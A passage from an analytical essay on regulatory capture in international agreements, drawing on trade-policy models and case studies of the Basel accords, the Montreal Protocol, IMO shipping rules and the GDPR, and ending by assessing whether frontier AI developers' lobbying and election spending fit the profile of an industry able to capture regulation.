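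When governments set tariffs separately, each ignores the harm it does to producers and politicians abroad. When they negotiate efficiently, the result is the same as if one mediator had taken bids from the lobbies of both countries. Suppose that both countries make a product, that one imports it from the other, and that the producers in each have a lobby but make up a negligible share of voters. The agreement then satisfies

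τ − τ* = X / (a·w·m) − X* / (a*·w·m*).

- τ is one plus the importing country's tariff rate, and τ* is one plus the exporting country's subsidy rate.
- X is the industry's output in the importing country.
- w is the world price.
- m measures how strongly that country's trade responds to its own price.
- An asterisk marks the same quantity for the exporting country.

The left side is the gap between the prices in the two countries, as a share of the world price. Each term on the right measures the political strength of one country's industry. If the importing country's term is 0.3 and the exporting country's is 0.1, producers in the importing country receive a higher price than those in the exporting country, by 20 per cent of the world price. If both terms are 0.3, they cancel, and prices, output and profits are the same as under free trade, even though both industries have lobbied.

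An industry's term is larger when it produces more, when its government cares less about voters, and when trade responds less to price. An industry with a lobby always does better from the talks than under free trade if its foreign rival has no lobby. Grossman and Helpman thought there was little evidence for this kind of bargaining. They cited one study in which American tariffs had fallen most in industries where Canadian producers had the largest share of the American market.

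The cancelling also depends on each lobby dealing only with its own government. In a footnote, Grossman and Helpman let lobbies contribute to politicians in either country. Every lobby then gives its money to whichever government is easier to sway, and the lower value of a applies to both terms of the equation. One easily swayed government therefore makes every lobby in the negotiation more powerful. This version may describe a multinational company with staff and investments in many capitals better than the main model does.

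### When a government wants to tie its own hands

A treaty might also free a government from its own lobbies. Giovanni Maggi and Andrés Rodríguez-Clare first made this argument in 1998. If investors expect the government to protect an industry, they put too much money into it and then lobby for the protection they expected. The government gets contributions in return for each tariff, but nothing compensates it for the money already invested in the wrong industry. It may therefore want to sign a treaty before the next round of investment, so that offering protection would bring retaliation.

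Maggi and Rodriguez-Clare (2007), in *A Political-Economy Theory of Trade Agreements*, combined the usual reason for a trade treaty, which is to stop countries from using tariffs to shift world prices in their own favour, with governments' wish to commit themselves against domestic lobbies. They found that tariffs fall further when capital can easily move between industries, and also when governments are more politically motivated, as long as the wish to commit is strong enough. A government that finds it hard to refuse its lobbies may therefore gain a good deal from a treaty that prevents it from giving them what they want.

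A government that expected AI developers to press for an exemption after every new model might want a treaty for the same reason. But the argument works best if lobbies have less influence over the treaty than over ordinary decisions at home. If the industry helps write the treaty, the government may commit itself to rules the industry wanted.

### When lobbies from different countries agree

In *What Do Trade Agreements Really Do?*, Rodrik (2018) doubted that trade agreements still weaken special interests. They may restrain companies that want protection from imports, but they may also strengthen "a different set of rent-seeking interests and politically well-connected firms", such as international banks, pharmaceutical companies and multinationals. He accepted that agreements could still bring mutually beneficial trade or raise global standards. But because agreements now deal less with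 tariffs and more with countries' domestic rules, he thought economists should worry more that an agreement might only move money from some people to others.

The average trade agreement signed between 1990 and 1994 had 11 provisions, while the average for 2010 to 2015 was 23, according to World Bank research that Maggi and Ossa cite. Many agreements let foreign investors, though seldom ordinary citizens, sue a government before an arbitration tribunal.

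The WTO's agreement on intellectual property, known as TRIPS, is the case that best fits Rodrik's argument. The United States, the European Union and Japan pushed it through against strong opposition from Brazil, India and China. It requires members to protect foreign inventions with patents for at least 20 years, and India had previously granted no patents on medicines themselves. Critics object that it lets companies from rich countries charge people in poorer countries more. Many of the customers had governments in the negotiations, but the agreement still favoured the producers. The two-country price example would not have predicted this, because it leaves out the pressure powerful states can apply through the rest of a trade package.

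In *Are Trade Agreements Good For You?*, Maggi and Ossa (2020) turned Rodrik's worry into a formal model. They found that whether producers in different countries want the same thing depends on the kind of rule.

A product standard applies to whatever is sold in a country, no matter where it was made. If one country relaxes its limits on polluting cars, car makers everywhere can benefit, because people buy more cars and the world price rises. A process standard, such as a safety rule for factories, applies to production inside a country. Each industry would like a looser process standard at home and a stricter one for its rivals abroad.

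Negotiations over product standards bring together lobbies that agree, which increases their combined influence. If the lobbies are strong enough, the agreement makes the standards too loose and leaves people worse off than if each country had decided alone. Maggi and Ossa (2023) confirmed this result in the published version of the model, *The Political Economy of International Regulatory Cooperation*.

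Negotiations over process standards set lobbies against one another, so an agreement usually does more good when lobbies are strong. But it can do harm when they are moderately strong. In the model, each government acting alone would make these standards too strict, and some lobbying can offset that error.

A limit on which AI models companies may release would be a product standard, and security rules for the data centres where they train models would be a process standard. Developers in different countries could all gain from a looser release rule, while each might like its foreign rivals to face stricter security rules. If the economic model is right, lobbying is more dangerous in talks about release than in talks about training.

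This comparison has two large gaps. Maggi and Ossa assumed that poor standards cause harm only in the country that sets them, and they acknowledged that harm across borders would add a reason to cooperate. An AI system released in one country could cause a disaster in another, so an agreement might be worth having even if lobbies had weakened it. They also modeled competitive industries that want lower costs or higher prices, not a few incumbents that want to keep out newcomers. If the incumbents were in several countries, their lobbies could agree on a stricter rule as easily as on a looser one.

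### Which firms lobby for trade deals

The model of opposing lobbies and Rodrik's argument imply different things about who will lobby. If exporters and threatened domestic producers balance each other, both should spend money on lobbying. Blanga-Gubbay, Conconi and Parenti (2022) checked this in *Lobbying for Globalization*, using the reports that American law has required lobbyists to file since 1995. They found 803 reports, from 112 companies, that named the bills to approve 12 free trade agreements.

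The companies supported the agreement in more than 99 per cent of cases. They were mostly very large, with an average of 159,000 employees, and about 90 per cent of them exported, imported or owned operations abroad. AT&T, Boeing, Chevron and Pfizer were among the biggest spenders. On average, a company spent about $253,000 a year on each agreement it lobbied for.

About 30 per cent of the reports stated the company's position clearly. For the rest, Blanga-Gubbay and colleagues relied on the company's public statements. They also estimated how much of each company's lobbying budget went to trade, because the reports do not divide spending by subject. An error in these estimates could change the spending figures, but it would not explain why almost no company lobbied against an agreement.

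Trade unions lobbied against the trade agreements, but manufacturing companies spent 58 times as much. Many smaller companies would also have gained from the agreements but left the lobbying to the large ones, as Olson's theory would suggest. The losers were often small companies in the same industries as the winners. For example, the agreement between the United States and South Korea could help a company like Nike, which buys and sells around the world, and hurt a small American shoemaker that sells only at home.

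Blanga-Gubbay and colleagues say their model would predict that large firms lobby for higher tariffs if Congress were deciding on a single industry. A free trade agreement, by contrast, covers nearly all industries and opens foreign markets in return, so the largest firms have more to gain than the losers have to lose. What negotiators include in an agreement can therefore determine which companies lobby and on which side.

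This is good evidence for Rodrik's claim about who campaigns for trade agreements, at least in the United States. It is weaker evidence that the agreements harm the public, because a deal can benefit both large exporters and their customers. It also doesn't show that lobbying decides the result. Companies spent more when legislators seemed likely to oppose an agreement, so high spending can be a sign that the agreement has weak support. In 2016, 276 companies filed 1,041 reports in support of the Trans-Pacific Partnership, but Congress never voted on it.

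### Predictions for rules among states

The table compares a rule made by one state with a similar rule made by several, on the assumption that the industry is the same in both cases.

| | Within one state | Among several states | Change for the industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices and other burdens on customers | Customers can vote, so the price stays below the monopoly level | The price is higher where customers live abroad, unless their governments bargain for them | Helps |
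| Limits the industry opposes | A majority can impose them, often after a scandal | One important state can weaken them by refusing | Helps |
| Barriers to entry the industry wants | One government can grant them | Every state from which rivals could sell has to take part | Hurts |
| Threats to relocate | Moving within the country offers no escape from a national rule | Threats are credible until the main alternatives adopt the same rule | Helps at first, then fades |
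| Public campaigns | Campaigners need to organise in one country | Campaigners can stop an agreement more easily than they can create one | Helps against new limits, hurts if the industry wants the agreement |
| Blame for a bad rule | Voters can identify the politicians responsible | Each government can blame the others | Mostly helps |
| Lobbies with opposite aims in different countries | Each presses its own government and can ignore the others | They partly cancel out | Hurts |
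| Lobbies with the same aim in different countries | Each presses its own government | Their combined influence grows | Helps |
| Repeal | One legislature can end the rule | The parties must agree to change it, or a state must withdraw | Helps if the rule favours the industry, hurts if it does not |

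## Tests from banking, ozone, shipping and data protection

Several international rules are old enough that researchers have worked out who gained and who lost from them. The four cases below turned out very differently, and in two of them the industry opposed a rule that some of its members later profited from.

### The 1988 Basel accord

A bank's capital is mostly its shareholders' money, and it absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Banks prefer to hold little of it because borrowed money is cheaper. Lall (2012), in *From failure to failure*, attributes the lower cost of borrowing to tax advantages and the expectation that governments will rescue failing banks.

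In December 1987 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central bankers and bank supervisors from about a dozen rich countries, agreed that international banks should hold capital worth at least 8 per cent of their assets, weighted by risk. A loan to a company counted in full, a mortgage counted half, and a loan to a rich country's government was not counted. A bank that lent $100 million therefore needed $8 million of capital if the borrowers were companies, $4 million if they were home buyers and none if the borrower was the American government.

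The market-failure account of this accord starts from competition between governments. The political scientist Ethan Kapstein set it out in *Resolving the regulator's dilemma* (1989), with an example of two banks that each hold $100 of assets. One has $5 of capital and the other $2.50, and the shareholders of both want a 50 per cent return. The first bank has to earn $2.50 and the second only $1.25, so the second can charge its customers less. Each government is tempted to give its own banks this advantage, although all of them would be safer if none did. In Kapstein's account, the United States and Britain led the others in solving this problem, helped by a growing shared understanding of the risks, and everyone gained.

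Oatley and Nabors (1998), in *Redistributive Cooperation*, argue that American politicians proposed the accord to solve a problem at home and meant it to move income from Japanese banks to American ones. They deny that there were joint gains. Other governments agreed only after the United States used the importance of its financial markets to make the existing arrangement impossible to keep.

The problem at home was the Latin American debt crisis, which Oatley's later *The Dilemmas of International Financial Regulation* describes in more detail. The nine largest American commercial banks had lent 140 per cent of their capital to Mexico, Argentina and Brazil, and all three became unable to pay. The International Monetary Fund planned to lend these governments money to service their debts, and asked the United States to contribute $8.4 billion. Congress agreed, but in return it wanted American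 banks to hold more capital. The banks objected that they were already losing business to Japanese rivals, which had looser rules. Congress therefore tied the higher requirement to an international agreement that would cover Japanese banks too.

The pressure on Japan is consistent with both accounts, because a country whose banks profit from loose rules will resist even an agreement that makes the world safer. The bankers' complaint is better evidence for Oatley and Nabors, because it was about competitors' costs rather than the danger of a foreign bank failing. But Congress did want safer banks, and it could have wanted to raise competitors' costs as well.

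The accord fits the later, weaker form of the economic theory better than Stigler's original claim. American banks didn't ask for higher capital requirements, but once they expected to face them, they wanted their rivals to face them too, as the theory predicts for firms already bound by a rule at home.

The risk weights also had unplanned effects. Banks had to hold as much capital against a loan to an extremely safe company as against a loan to a heavily indebted start-up. The start-up paid more interest, so banks had a reason to prefer it. They could also package good loans as securities and move them off their books. According to Oatley, the Federal Reserve estimated that such securities came to more than a quarter of the total assets of the ten largest American banks.

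### Basel II and the banks' own models

In 1998 the committee began to replace the accord. It promised that the new version, Basel II, would at least maintain the overall level of capital and would promote equal competition among banks. Lall argues that by the time the committee finished in 2004, large international banks had captured the process and the committee had failed to achieve either goal.

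The most important change let large banks use their own models to estimate how risky their loans were. The lower the estimate, the less capital the bank needed. Lall cites the economist Martin Hellwig's observation that, before the 2008 crisis, some large banks reported capital of 10 per cent while holding equity worth 2 per cent of their assets. Both figures can be correct if the models count each $100 of assets as $20.

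Smaller banks could not afford such models and had to use standard weights. In a 2006 study, the committee estimated that capital requirements would fall by up to 26.7 per cent for banks with the most advanced models and rise by 1.7 per cent for banks on the standard method.

Lall's evidence for capture is mainly the order of events. The Institute of International Finance (IIF), a lobby for large banks, began asking for the use of internal models in 1997. Regulators were sceptical at first. Economists at the Bank of England saw "significant hurdles", and two economists at the Federal Reserve found that large American banks' rating systems were less advanced than people had assumed. The committee's first draft, in 1999, covered the idea in a few paragraphs. After more lobbying, every member had accepted it by mid-2000, and the second draft, in 2001, set it out in detail.

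Small banks mostly learned of the change from that second draft. The vice-president of an American community bankers' association told Lall that by then the approach was "already set in stone". The central banks of India and China also objected, but the committee made only minor changes.

The committee also dropped a proposed capital charge for credit derivatives in 2001 after the derivatives industry objected. It had proposed a 20 per cent risk weight for the safest securities made from packaged loans, but set the final figure at 7 per cent for banks with advanced models. This reduced the capital those banks would need to hold $100 million of these securities from $1.6 million to $560,000.

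Lall thinks the large banks won because they knew what the committee was planning, and not simply because they were rich. The five American banks with the most influence on the accord held only 36 per cent of the country's deposits. The banks learned of the committee's plans because their lobbyists and its members knew one another. The committee's longest-serving chairman had helped to found the IIF, and William McDonough, who chaired it during most of the work on Basel II, was a close friend of the IIF's managing director. In Lall's view, arriving early matters most when no legislature will examine the result properly. Once banks have begun to spend money on new systems, anyone who arrives later has to ask the regulators to start again.

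*Transnational regulatory capture?* (Young 2012) examined the same negotiations through archives and interviews and reached a different conclusion. Young agreed that lobbyists had unprecedented access but found that it did not always give them influence. When they did have influence, the rules sometimes became stricter. His earlier doctoral thesis, *Private sector influence and the international political economy of banking regulation* (Young 2010), compared lobbying campaigns in five countries and at the international level. Conflict among businesses strongly affected whether a campaign succeeded. No single condition was enough for success, and the combination that did work was easily disrupted.

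Lall and Young disagree partly because they studied different things. Lall followed a few important provisions on which the industry got its way, while Young also examined campaigns that failed. Lall's account of the internal models is still strong. It nearly meets Carpenter and Moss's standard of proof, since the committee had declared its aims in advance, the rules moved away from those aims, and the IIF had worked for the change. But regulators may have been honestly persuaded that models measured risk better than the crude weights of 1988. One former committee member told Lall that the industry had convinced them that credit derivatives needed less capital.

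### How regulators voted

The committee keeps its discussions secret, but someone leaked its members' positions to the trade journal Risk.net. *The Political Economy of Financial Regulation* (Haselmann, Sarkar and colleagues, 2022) compares these positions with banks' public responses on 30 issues from Basel II and its successor, Basel III. It covers regulators from the United States, Britain, Germany, France and Japan.

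If a country's largest bank opposed a proposal, the country's regulator was 30 per cent more likely to oppose it too. The effect was stronger when the proposal threatened that bank more than its foreign rivals. The views of smaller banks made no difference, even in countries where they together held a larger share of the market.

Haselmann and colleagues found that regulators supported the largest bank no matter how important it was to the economy, and that those who had once worked for a large bank supported it most. Both results are reasons to doubt that regulators supported the bank because its failure would endanger the whole economy. The second may partly reflect how people who have worked for a large bank think about banking, and it doesn't prove that anyone was returning a favour.

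The Basel Committee diluted, delayed or dropped 11 of the 30 proposals. It was most likely to do so when a proposal affected member countries' largest banks differently. This counts against the prediction that lobbies with opposite aims will partly cancel out. In Grossman and Helpman's model, governments bargain over a tariff and can compensate one another, but the committee needed unanimity, so any regulator could block a proposal. American and British regulators protected investment banks, other European regulators resisted higher capital requirements, and the rules became weaker in both areas.

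Basel III shows how much the verdict depends on the starting point. After the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, took up the issue of bank capital themselves. The committee published demanding proposals in December 2009, and the IIF's managing director complained that politics was driving the agenda. The details went back to the committee in 2010. By then, economies were growing again and the public was less interested.

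The IIF warned that raising capital requirements by two percentage points would cut output in the euro area, the United States and Japan by 3.1 per cent by 2015. The committee and another international body estimated a loss of 0.38 per cent over five years. The regulators still chose a smaller increase than many reformers wanted, and gave banks until 2019 to complete it. They also set a simple limit on borrowing that did not depend on the banks' models, but it was so loose that a bank could hold assets worth 33 times its capital.

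Lall counts this as a second failure. Yet the minimum for the best kind of capital rose from 2 to 4.5 per cent, or to 7 per cent with an added buffer. Commain (2022) points out that Basel III also introduced several demanding tools that the industry had strongly opposed. Large banks ended up with weaker rules than first proposed but stricter ones than they had before. Macartney, Howarth and James, in *Bank Power and Public Policy*, complain that scholars too readily treat any result banks like as proof of capture.

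Banks had another opportunity when each country put the agreement into its own law. In 2023, American agencies proposed strict rules for the last part of Basel III. They withdrew that proposal in March 2026 and issued new proposals (R Street Institute, *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update*, 2026). The new version had no deadline (Bautzer and Wilkes, *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*, 2026).

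### Why DuPont changed sides on ozone

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were cheap, non-toxic chemicals used in refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland suggested that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet radiation.

Very few companies made CFCs. When the industry began to test substitutes jointly in the late 1980s, the programmes had 13 founding members from around the world, according to Falkner's *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (2005). The American company DuPont was the largest producer. In the mid-1970s it had more than half of American capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's, according to Maxwell and Briscoe's *There's Money in the Air* (1997). By Olson's reasoning, such a group should have organised easily against the billions of people who each faced a slightly higher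 risk of skin cancer.

The CFC industry did organise, and after losing an early fight over spray cans it mostly resisted further controls for about ten years. In the 1970s American consumers turned against spray cans that contained CFCs, and the government banned most of them. European companies went on selling CFCs for this use. Maxwell and Briscoe estimate that American producers lost 20 per cent of the world market because of the ban. It also left them with too many factories, and the inflation-adjusted price of CFCs did not rise for more than a decade. When the Environmental Protection Agency proposed wider controls in 1980, DuPont helped to set up a trade association to oppose them.

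In September 1986 the company announced that it would support international limits. A year later, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required a 50 per cent cut in CFCs by the end of the century.

One explanation is that DuPont stood to profit. CFCs had become a cheap commodity with low margins. The substitutes would be harder to make, which suited a company with large research laboratories, and DuPont expected them to sell for five to ten times as much. No customer would pay that price while CFCs were available, so the substitutes would have a market only if governments restricted CFCs. Refrigerator buyers would hardly notice the increase, because CFCs made up only a small part of a refrigerator's price.

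In *Du Pont's position on CFCs*, a company executive described DuPont's decision to stop making CFCs as a response to recent scientific advances. British scientists had reported the ozone hole over Antarctica in 1985, and in June 1986 two DuPont scientists began a new review. They concluded that growing CFC production would seriously reduce ozone in almost every case they tested.

Neither profit nor scientific evidence works well alone as an explanation. DuPont's margins had been poor since the 1970s, and it spent about $70 million that decade on research into substitutes. But it stopped that research in the early 1980s and kept resisting controls, so profit doesn't explain why it changed its position in 1986. The scientific evidence explains the timing better, but European producers could read the same research, and France's Atochem still opposed the treaty until the end of the negotiations.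 European companies had more to lose because they still sold CFCs for spray cans, and they suspected that DuPont had already found a substitute.

Maxwell and Briscoe combine the two. The ozone hole made strict American regulation look inevitable, even though scientists were still arguing about its cause. DuPont could then choose between a rule that bound only American companies, as the ban on spray cans had, and one that bound its foreign rivals too. Research and experience gave DuPont good reason to expect to do well under the second.

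DuPont's next change of position is harder to attribute to profit. In early March 1988 the company wrote to American senators that the evidence did not "point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions", according to a letter quoted in *Du Pont*, a Greenpeace critique. Later that month, an international panel of scientists reported that ozone had already declined over populated parts of the northern hemisphere. Within days, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether. An analyst quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Industry scrambles to find ozone-safe CFC substitutes* expected this to be good business, and it may have been, but the company's commercial prospects had not changed much in the three weeks between the letter and the announcement.

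*The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (2018) estimates that the Montreal Protocol has ended 99 per cent of the world's production of chemicals that destroy ozone. Consumers paid a little more and received protection in return. Large producers gained a new market, while smaller ones struggled to pay for the research.

The case supports the idea that a rule has a better chance when some companies can profit from it, as in Yandle's account of bootleggers and Baptists. It is poor evidence of capture, because policy moved towards the public interest. The companies had more influence over what replaced CFCs. Negotiators left one group of substitutes, HCFCs, out of the 1987 controls because they did less damage to the ozone layer. Companies quickly expanded production of one HCFC, although scientists warned in 1988 that it might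 soon be unacceptable. Falkner notes that governments later divided along the same lines as their companies. The British company ICI had invested in chemicals with no effect on ozone, and most European governments came to favour an early end to HCFCs. DuPont and other companies that made more use of HCFCs wanted to keep them longer, as did the United States.

### Shipping companies in national delegations

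Governments choose their own delegates to the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency that sets rules for ships. InfluenceMap, a research group that studies corporate lobbying on climate policy, reported in *Corporate Capture of the International Maritime Organization* (2017) that 31 per cent of the countries at a 2017 session of the IMO's environment committee had business representatives in their delegations.

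The anti-corruption group Transparency International raised the same concern in *Governance at the International Maritime Organisation* (2018). Company employees could speak for a country without declaring their interests, and journalists could not name the speakers without permission. Transparency International also found that Panama, Liberia, the Marshall Islands, Malta and the Bahamas paid about 44 per cent of member states' contributions to the IMO's budget. These countries register ships for foreign owners, who can move to another registry if they dislike the rules.

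The Marshall Islands had even handed its ship registry, and much of its work at the IMO, to a private company in Virginia. But its low-lying islands may not survive a large rise in sea level. In 2015 its foreign minister, Tony de Brum, went to the IMO in person to ask for an emissions target, and the country later became one of the strongest supporters of a charge on emissions. A government that gives a company access through a seat in its delegation can take that access back if it cares enough.

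For years the results suited an industry that wanted to avoid binding limits on its total emissions. In 2018 member states set a goal of cutting those emissions by at least half from 2008 levels by 2050. In 2023 they changed the goal to net zero by about 2050, but neither goal imposed obligations on individual ships.

Governments came close to adopting a binding rule in 2025. In April the environment committee voted 63 to 16 for a plan under which large ships would have to use cleaner fuel or pay for part of their emissions, at $100 to $380 a tonne. There were 24 abstentions, including some from Pacific island states that thought the plan too weak. Governments met in October to adopt it. The United States threatened supporters with tariffs, port fees and visa restrictions, and Saudi Arabia proposed adjourning the meeting for a year. The adjournment passed by 57 votes to 49, which ruled out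 adoption before October 2026. Greece and Cyprus, which both have large shipping industries, abstained, although most of the European Union wanted to go ahead.

The industry's main association, the International Chamber of Shipping, had supported the plan and said it was disappointed. The European Union had begun charging ships for their emissions in 2024, and the association preferred one worldwide rule to several regional ones. Some large tanker owners publicly opposed the plan.

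The 2018 and 2023 goals are roughly what the economic theory would predict for an industry with this much access, although many governments had their own reasons to avoid a strict limit. The 2025 vote is harder to explain as capture by shipping companies. Oil exporters stood to gain from the delay, and the country that did most to bring it about threatened other governments, a tactic that Stigler's theory does not cover.

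### The GDPR's unequal burden

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018. It restricts what organisations may do with information about people in the European Union, wherever the organisation is based. Fines can reach 4 per cent of a company's worldwide revenue.

Economists soon found signs that the law had favoured large firms. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg, 2023) tracked more than 27,000 popular websites and the outside companies that supplied them with services such as advertising and visitor statistics. In the week after the law took effect, websites used 15 per cent fewer of these suppliers for visitors from the European Union. They were more likely to drop small suppliers, and concentration among suppliers rose by 17 per cent.

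Economists usually measure concentration by adding up the squares of the firms' market shares. Suppose three suppliers have 50, 30 and 20 customers. Their shares are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the squares add up to 0.38. If the smallest supplier loses half its customers and the other two keep the same number, the sum rises by about 14 per cent, to 0.43. The largest supplier then faces a weaker competitor, even though it has gained no customers.

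In *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, Christian Peukert and colleagues (2022) found something similar among more than 110,000 websites. Every supplier lost business, but Google lost relatively less, so its market share grew.

Johnson and colleagues found that the overall changes had disappeared by the end of 2018, but concentration stayed higher in advertising, which regulators were watching most closely.

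Rebecca Janßen and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store. After the GDPR took effect, about a third of the available apps left the store and the number of new apps fell by half. Some of those apps may have been invasive ones that the law was meant to discourage, so not all of the loss can be counted as harm to consumers. Chinchih Chen, Carl Benedikt Frey and Giorgio Presidente (2022), in *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance*, estimated that companies exposed to the law lost 8 per cent of their profits on average. Small technology companies lost more, while large ones showed no clear loss.

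The history of the GDPR suggests that Google and Facebook did not obtain the law for themselves, although someone who inferred intentions from effects, as Stigler recommended, would conclude that they did. Large American technology companies lobbied to weaken it, and members of the European Parliament proposed nearly 4,000 amendments, some copied from lobbyists' papers. Then, in June 2013, Edward Snowden revealed how much personal data American intelligence agencies were collecting, partly from those same companies. In March 2014 the Parliament backed the law by 621 votes to 10. This history is much closer to Wilson's entrepreneurial politics than to client politics.

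The advantage for large firms has simpler explanations. Lawyers and new software cost a small firm more in relation to its revenue. A website owner who may be liable for suppliers' mistakes will prefer to use a few familiar ones, and people may be readier to give consent to a company whose name they recognise. All of this could happen without a plan by the companies that benefited. Regulators also enforced the law against such companies, and in 2023 Ireland's regulators fined Facebook's owner, Meta, €1.2 billion.

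The incumbents' attitude changed once the law was in force. In March 2019 Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called for more countries to adopt rules like the GDPR. By then Facebook had paid much of the cost of complying, which a competitor entering the market still faced. Noll and Owen had described the same change among established firms that first fought environmental laws and later defended them.

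### When industries won and lost

Industry did best when specialists settled the details after the public had stopped paying attention. The banks' greatest successes were in risk weights and model rules that few legislators could have explained. They lost ground while the G20's leaders were involved and recovered some of it afterwards. The technology companies lacked this advantage because the Snowden revelations drew public attention while the European Parliament was still working on the data protection text.

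Disagreement within the industry helped the other side only if the dissenters were powerful and spoke up in time. DuPont's change of position split the chemical industry a year before the treaty. Small banks disagreed with large ones just as strongly over internal models, but they raised their objections after the committee had decided.

Governments also found it easier to restrict a product when a major producer had something else to sell. The Montreal Protocol also covers the pesticide methyl bromide, but American strawberry growers had no equally good substitute, and the United States obtained exemptions for them for years after the 2005 deadline. Supporters of cleaner shipping fuel faced a similar difficulty because the fuel was expensive and oil exporters had no reason to want it.

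The decision rule mattered as well. At Basel, one refusal could block agreement, so regulators could protect their largest banks by holding out. The European Parliament decided by majority, so a few reluctant members could not stop the GDPR. The IMO also voted by majority in October 2025, but one powerful government changed the result by threatening others.

These conditions overlap too much to separate their effects with only four cases. The Basel rules were technical, negotiated in private and subject to unanimous approval, so it's impossible to tell which of these helped the banks most. The GDPR was also highly technical, but its opponents still lost, which suggests that complexity protects an industry less when the public is angry about something it can understand.

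## Do frontier developers fit the profile of a captor?

The economic theory implies that a captor, an industry able to obtain favourable rules, has few firms, large stakes, a shared aim, ample resources and unorganised opponents. Large banks had nearly all of these features when they persuaded the Basel Committee to accept the banks' own risk models. Frontier developers are few and rich, with a great deal at stake. It is less clear that they share an aim or that their opponents are unorganised.

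### Number and stakes

Only a few companies train the most capable models, and their income has grown very quickly. The American AI market earned about $41 billion in revenue in 2025 and by some measures had already passed $100 billion in 2026, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). The Center, which campaigns for stricter limits on political money, reported in September that OpenAI and Anthropic were each worth close to $1 trillion.

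Such companies easily meet Olson's condition for one member to pay for everyone. If a rule were worth 5 per cent of that $100 billion to the industry, or $5 billion a year, a $200 million campaign would cost 4 per cent of one year's gain. That is roughly what the industry is known to have spent on American politics in the latest election cycle. Any company that expected more than 4 per cent of the gain could pay for the whole campaign and still profit.

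Some developers have more at stake than others, however. A limit on releasing new models would threaten nearly all of OpenAI's and Anthropic's income, while Google still earns most of its money from advertising. Even so, frontier developers fit this part of the profile better than trucking companies did, because trucking had thousands of licensed carriers.

### Money and what it has bought

OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia spent about $7.5 million lobbying the American federal government in the third quarter of 2026, 61 per cent more than a year earlier, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, an investigation by the government watchdog POGO. The three companies have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million in the third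 quarter, the most of any large technology company.

Anthropic's lobbying spending has grown especially fast. It rose from $360,000 in the first quarter of 2025 to $1.6 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). In the second quarter it reached $1.97 million, more than either OpenAI or Nvidia spent, according to Stan's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026).

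Many other companies lobby on AI. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* put Washington lobbyists' income from AI work at almost $130 million in 2025, with Microsoft, Meta and Google spending the most. All these figures cover only federal lobbying in the United States and exclude lobbying in the states and Brussels, which large companies can also afford.

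The industry has spent far more on elections. Campaign Legal Center counted more than $180 million in donations from AI companies, executives and investors to political groups before the 2026 congressional elections. Much of it went to super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates.

*AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) describes two rival networks of super PACs. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife are also among its largest donors. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic.

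AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 seats in Congress, with poor results. The most they spent on a competitive race in November was $4.8 million, in support of Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Her Democratic opponent, who had called her "Data Center Darline", won the seat.

The most expensive fight was a Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, New York's law on frontier AI. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but Leading the Future did not get an opponent of regulation in his place, because the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

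White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, found that groups funded by the cryptocurrency and AI industries had backed the losing side in nine of the first twelve competitive races called. Most of the groups' money came from cryptocurrency companies, so this result is weaker evidence about the AI industry.

Super PACs often claim much better records than this. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) explains that they also give to candidates who were going to win anyway. The main cryptocurrency network's candidates won all 74 races in which they were the favourites, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

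A group that loses elections can still have influence if legislators fear becoming its next target. White thinks the cryptocurrency industry had this kind of power and has now lost much of it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. The developers have the resources the theory requires, but in 2026 these resources bought few victories in contested elections.

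### Whether developers want the same things

The two networks spent about $23 million on opposite sides of one primary, a strong sign that the industry lacks a shared aim. Developers disagree about much else too.

One dispute is over open-weight models, which anyone can download and run because the developer has published the numbers that training produced. In July 2026 Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other signatories published a letter defending such models (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*). The letter asked American policymakers to avoid broad restrictions on them (Miller, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft urge US to avoid broad restrictions on open AI models*). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not sign at first, but OpenAI soon did (TechRadar, *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta*).

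Nvidia has a commercial reason for its position, because it sells chips both to people who run open models and to the companies that compete with them. For the same reason, it wants to sell advanced chips to China, while Anthropic has argued for strict controls on those sales. Export controls were among the main subjects of Anthropic's lobbying in the second quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).

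Developers also differ over new laws. In September 2026 OpenAI was the company most supportive of Senate talks on a bipartisan AI bill, according to *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026). In *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed*, Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues (2026) compared the requests of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They found many urgent calls for regulation but few definite rules, and noted that some of the companies' competitors had objected.

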